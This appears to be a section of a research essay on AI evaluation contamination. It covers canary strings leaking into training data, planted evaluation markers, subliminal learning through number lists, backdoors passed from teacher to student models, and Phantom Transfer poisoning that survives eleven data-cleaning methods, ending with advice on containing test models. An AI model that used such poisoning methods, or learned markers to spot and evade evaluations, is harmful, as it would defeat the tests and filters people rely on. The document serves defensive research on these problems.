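Benchmark canary strings show that such text does get into training data. The BIG-bench string was meant to help developers filter out the benchmark and discussions of it, but *Reasons to care about Canary Strings* reports that it turned up in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and later in Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* also found that Gemini 3 could reliably recite the string. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 are the latest documented cases, though Google and Anthropic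 have released newer models since.

The second post concludes that Google probably trained Gemini on a broad set of benchmark data. The string alone doesn't show this, since a model could have learned the string from discussions. A Google employee replied that the company filters out text containing benchmark questions, whether or not the canary string is present, and considers this the stronger method. It may well be stronger for keeping answers out of the training data, but it could let through an article that explains how a test works without quoting any of its questions.

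A model may learn a planted marker's association just by reading an explanation of it. A description of the "esk" experiment could teach a new model to associate "esk" with evaluation before anyone plants anything. The marker would then no longer be neutral, and an evaluator who reused it could mistake the effect of that reading for a result of the test. How much text this would take is unknown, but the vermilion effect took very little.

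Evaluators can publish the method but keep the marker secret, much as cryptographers publish an algorithm but not the key. If they choose a new marker at random for each test, a model can't identify the new token from descriptions of earlier tests. It might still treat any strange habit in its replies as a possible sign of a test.

### Traits that pass through numbers

A planted association can also reach models that nobody meant to alter. One route is subliminal learning, the effect that let lists of numbers carry a preference for German. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. The experiment has four steps, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out:

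1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats.
2. They ask it to continue lists of numbers, and discard any reply that contains anything else.
3. They fine-tune a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the lists without telling it about cats.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it often names the cat.

A theoretical argument in the original paper explains why this can happen when teacher and student start from the same weights. In simplified form, suppose that fine-tuning gave the teacher its trait by changing its weights by a small amount Δ. For any input x, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(x)Δ, where J(x) is the matrix that describes how each output changes with each weight. If the student takes one small training step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ. The overlap between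 this change and the teacher's is

Δ · (η·J(x)ᵀJ(x)Δ) = η·‖J(x)Δ‖² ≥ 0

The step therefore can't move the student away from the teacher's change, whatever x is about. The step may move the student only slightly towards that change, so the argument shows that transfer is possible but not that it will be strong.

The strength of the transfer varies widely in practice. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained student models on 25,800 lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. A student trained through the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat 87% of the time, but a student whose weights could all change named it only 3% of the time. Nief and colleagues had concluded that the effect was an artefact of LoRA. Feng and colleagues disagree, because full fine-tuning also passed on the preference when they used far more lists.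 Restricting how much a model can change is a common way to limit side effects, but here it made the transfer stronger.

Nief and colleagues also found that whether a transferred trait appears can depend on the system prompt. Using a prompt that introduced the student model as ChatGPT, they trained it to love wolves. When tested with the same prompt, the student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers, compared with only 0.9% under the default prompt of the underlying model, Qwen. A developer who checks a model under only one prompt could therefore miss such a trait.

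Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) showed in *Beyond Owls* that a planted backdoor can pass from teacher to student through numbers, as simpler traits like animal preferences can. Their teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name and in English otherwise. They selected about 90,000 of its number lists and trained three students to match the teacher's probabilities for each number. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name (15.0% to 38.8% across the three students) and on none of the others.

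When Dubiński and colleagues used only the numbers the teacher wrote, without its probabilities, they needed 4.5 million lists. The student reached 17.0% at one point but ended at 8.5%. Other abilities passed on more easily. A teacher trained to count letters answered 11,000 ordinary requests, and a student trained on the text of those answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% on letter counting.

### Transfer between different models

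Subliminal learning through numbers is usually much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested preferences for cats, dogs and tigers between the OLMo and Qwen models and found no transfer in either direction. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) found some transfer, using many training runs with small models. The table shows how many students preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and the median rise in the animal's probability among those students.

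| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architecture (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

The first four rows are for Pythia models. All of the percentages are far above chance, so shared starting weights aren't necessary, but they make a large difference to the size of the effect.

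Ordinary text can carry a preference between model families much more effectively. In *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026), a teacher model with a hidden preference for Catholicism, Stalin, Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom gave short answers to everyday requests. The researchers removed every answer that matched any of about 100 patterns for the subject or in which another model detected favourable sentiment. Student models from other families still picked up the preference from the remaining answers. After training on answers from Google's Gemma 3, GPT-4.1 named Reagan in 80% of its answers to questions about its favourite figure, whereas models trained on clean answers almost never did.

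Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data, and none consistently stopped the transfer. GPT-4.1 still named Reagan 60% of the time when another model paraphrased every answer, and 64% of the time when the data was screened by a filter given the subject and method of the attack. One classifier trained on the poisoned data eliminated a smaller model's preference for Stalin, but it failed on the other three subjects.

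The transfer probably relies on traces of meaning in the text. Feng and colleagues cite later work in which people and language models could often identify the hidden preference by reading the data. For example, one answer filtered out of the United Kingdom data listed "bin liners" among things people forget to buy for a party, where an American would write "trash bags". Any model that has read enough English can pick up such a hint, whatever weights it started from. If this explanation is right, Phantom Transfer is a different effect from subliminal learning through numbers.

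If so, a link between rudeness and "vonk" should be less likely than a fondness for Britain to cross between families, because models share no knowledge that connects the word to rudeness. This is an inference, and it doesn't apply to every arbitrary link. Draganov and colleagues also planted a backdoor that made models favour Catholicism when the prompt mentioned Reagan, and it worked in all four students. Both halves of that link have meanings that can influence the wording of a text. The reverse link, from Catholicism to Reagan, worked much less well.

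Mixing in clean data weakened Phantom Transfer. Its strength depended on the percentage of poisoned examples, so 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found that, for backdoors with rare triggers, the number of poisoned examples mattered most. A plausible reason is that clean examples contradict a preference that is always present, but not a behaviour that appears only after a rare trigger.

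### Containing a test model

The rule against training other models on a test model's outputs has the most direct support. If the outputs contain the marker, another model can learn the link in the ordinary way. Deleting the marker isn't enough, because Dubiński and colleagues passed on a backdoor through lists that contained neither its trigger nor its payload. Their experiment used a trigger, so extending the rule to markers is a fairly safe inference.

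Small amounts of stray text are probably less dangerous. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually require tens of thousands of examples. Evaluators should be more careful with a test model's token probabilities. When Tang and colleagues trained students on a teacher's probabilities, a few hundred texts, each used many times, produced about 90% of the effect of 20,000 texts. Evaluators should also avoid using a test model to choose training data for other models. Feng and colleagues describe a method that passes on a preference by selecting examples from an existing dataset, without the teacher writing anything. The method selects examples for that purpose, so the risk from ordinary grading or filtering is unknown.

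The case for planting the marker in a disposable copy is also an inference. Fine-tuning can change unrelated behaviour, and some backdoors survive later training, so evaluators can't be sure of restoring an altered model. But the copy has the same starting weights as the original, and subliminal learning is strongest between models that share starting weights. The copy's outputs are therefore most likely to affect the original, or a successor built from the same weights, if either is trained on them. Evaluators need to delete the copy and also keep its outputs out of the developer's training data.

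The advice to keep markers private is inferred from the leaked canary strings, since no one has shown a model using a published description to evade a marker. The advice to keep a record is based on good practice, not experiments. Without a record, a researcher who later finds that a model writes "vonk" after rude messages can't tell whether it comes from an old test or an attack. The record should identify the altered copy and include the marker, the target concept, the training data and the marker's probabilities before training. Evaluators can keep the record secret and still prove later what they planted by publishing a cryptographic hash of it, a short code that anyone can check against the record once it is public. They should add a long random string to the record before hashing it, or someone could find the marker by trying every likely word.

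Withholding the copy makes the result harder for others to check. Shenoy and colleagues published their test models, and access to them helped Kutsyk and Zieliński show where the introspection adapter fails. A possible compromise is to release a second copy with a different marker planted in the same way, labelled as unsuitable for producing training data. Other researchers could then test the method without learning the marker that is still in use.
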